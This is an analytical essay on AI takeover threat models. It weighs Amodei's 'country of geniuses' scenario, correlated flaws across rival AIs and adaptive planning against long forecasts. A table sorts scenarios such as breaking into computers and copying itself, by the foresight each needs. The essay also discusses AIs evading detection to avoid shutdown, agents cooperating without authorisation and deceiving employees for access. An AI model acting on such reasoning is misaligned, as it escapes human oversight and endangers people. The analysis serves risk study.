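*The Adolescence of Technology* imagines a country of 50 million AI geniuses who take ten mental steps for every one a human takes. Amodei thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. It could divide its efforts among hacking, weapons research, diplomacy and building relationships. The geniuses would have no bodies, but they could take over existing robots, design new ones, or pay people who never learn whom they are working for. Amodei doesn't think AI will inevitably seek power, and he believes people can manage the risk.

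The closest thing in this essay to the premise is a "virtual Bismarck", an AI strategy adviser named after the nineteenth-century German chancellor. Such an adviser would be valuable without forecasting the century, as long as its advice was slightly better than the other side's. The rest of the scenario depends on skill, speed and numbers.

### Would rival machines keep one another in check?

Barak and Edelman expect plenty of conflict but no single winner, because all sides will have AI. Amodei doubts that this balance would hold, partly because the systems may be too alike. Companies use similar training methods, and many systems may come from a few base models. Suppose there are ten AI systems and each has a 1% chance of turning against people. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least six fail is about one in five billion. If all ten share the same flaw, that chance could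 be as high as 1%.

Two AIs with the same flaw would not necessarily be allies, since they would be rivals if each wanted control for itself. They might still work together for a while, as human rivals do. In August 2026, METR described many AI agents acting together without authorisation, which shows that AIs can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend.

A balance could also fail because one side pulls ahead. Amodei argues that if each generation of AI helps build the next, the leader may be able to extend its lead until nobody can catch up. How likely this is depends on how fast AI can improve itself, which remains uncertain. Such a leader wouldn't need to predict far into the future, because its opponents' weaker machines would predict even less far.

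### Which dangers depend on long forecasts?

A planner who can respond to failures is more likely to succeed than one who, like many geniuses in fiction, follows an intricate plan made entirely in advance. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of going as expected. Without retries, the whole plan works only 12% of the time. If the planner can notice a failure and try each step a second time with the same odds, the chance of success rises to 82%. Sotala similarly argues that no AI could write a complete plan for conquering the world, but that it might adapt to events faster than its opponents, as good players do in most games.

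One of Barak and Edelman's readers argued that an AI with no advantage in long plans would instead choose short, simple ones in areas where it was strong, such as breaking into computers and copying itself onto them. Risk scenarios can be sorted by how much foresight they require.

| Scenario | Foresight it needs | Do the limits on prediction undermine it? |
|---|---|---|
| One small act today brings down a chosen government in twenty years | An exact chain of events over decades | Yes |
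| A secret plan works out every human reaction in advance | Detailed forecasts of many people over years | Yes |
| An AI gradually gains money and influence | Slightly better short forecasts than its rivals | No |
| An AI breaks into computers and copies itself | How software and its defenders will behave over the next hours or days | No |
| Someone uses AI to create and release a dangerous virus | Roughly how the virus would spread | No |
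| Swarms of armed drones defeat an army | How a battle will develop over the next minutes or days | No |

The table covers only prediction. The last four scenarios could also fail because an AI lacks the laboratory, factories or money, or never wants to carry them out.

Unpredictability also gives people some protection in those four cases, if they are watching. The chance of success is 82% only if a failed step has no consequences. If people notice the first failure and shut the AI down, the chance falls back to 12%. An AI that couldn't be sure of staying undetected would have a reason not to try, although it might try anyway if it expected people to shut it down soon or a rival AI to act first.

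People have more time to respond in some scenarios than in others. A virus spreads by itself, while the defenders have to organise tests, vaccines and treatment for millions of people. Amodei thinks defenders have better prospects against hacking, and Barak and Edelman hope AI will help people write software they can prove secure. Kosoy warns that such a proof guarantees security only if its assumptions are true. A proof about a program, for instance, doesn't protect against a flaw in the chip that runs it.

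Other dangers require hardly any intelligence. In *Trust and Cooperation*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2022) complains that people discussing an intelligence explosion give too little attention to limited resources and chaos. Kuipers thinks the real threat in these stories is "super-power" rather than "super-intelligence". An AI much less intelligent than a person could destroy a civilisation if somebody put it in charge of nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings.

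*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence has always been a way to get power, and that powerful people who are not especially clever hire people who are. This is a fair objection to treating intelligence and power as separate. An AI could guess a password or deceive an employee to gain access that nobody meant to give it. But a weapon that already runs without human approval is much easier to take over than one that needs it, so decisions about what to connect to AI matter however intelligent the AI is.

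In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. If the system had been able to launch missiles itself, it could have started a nuclear war without predicting anything correctly.
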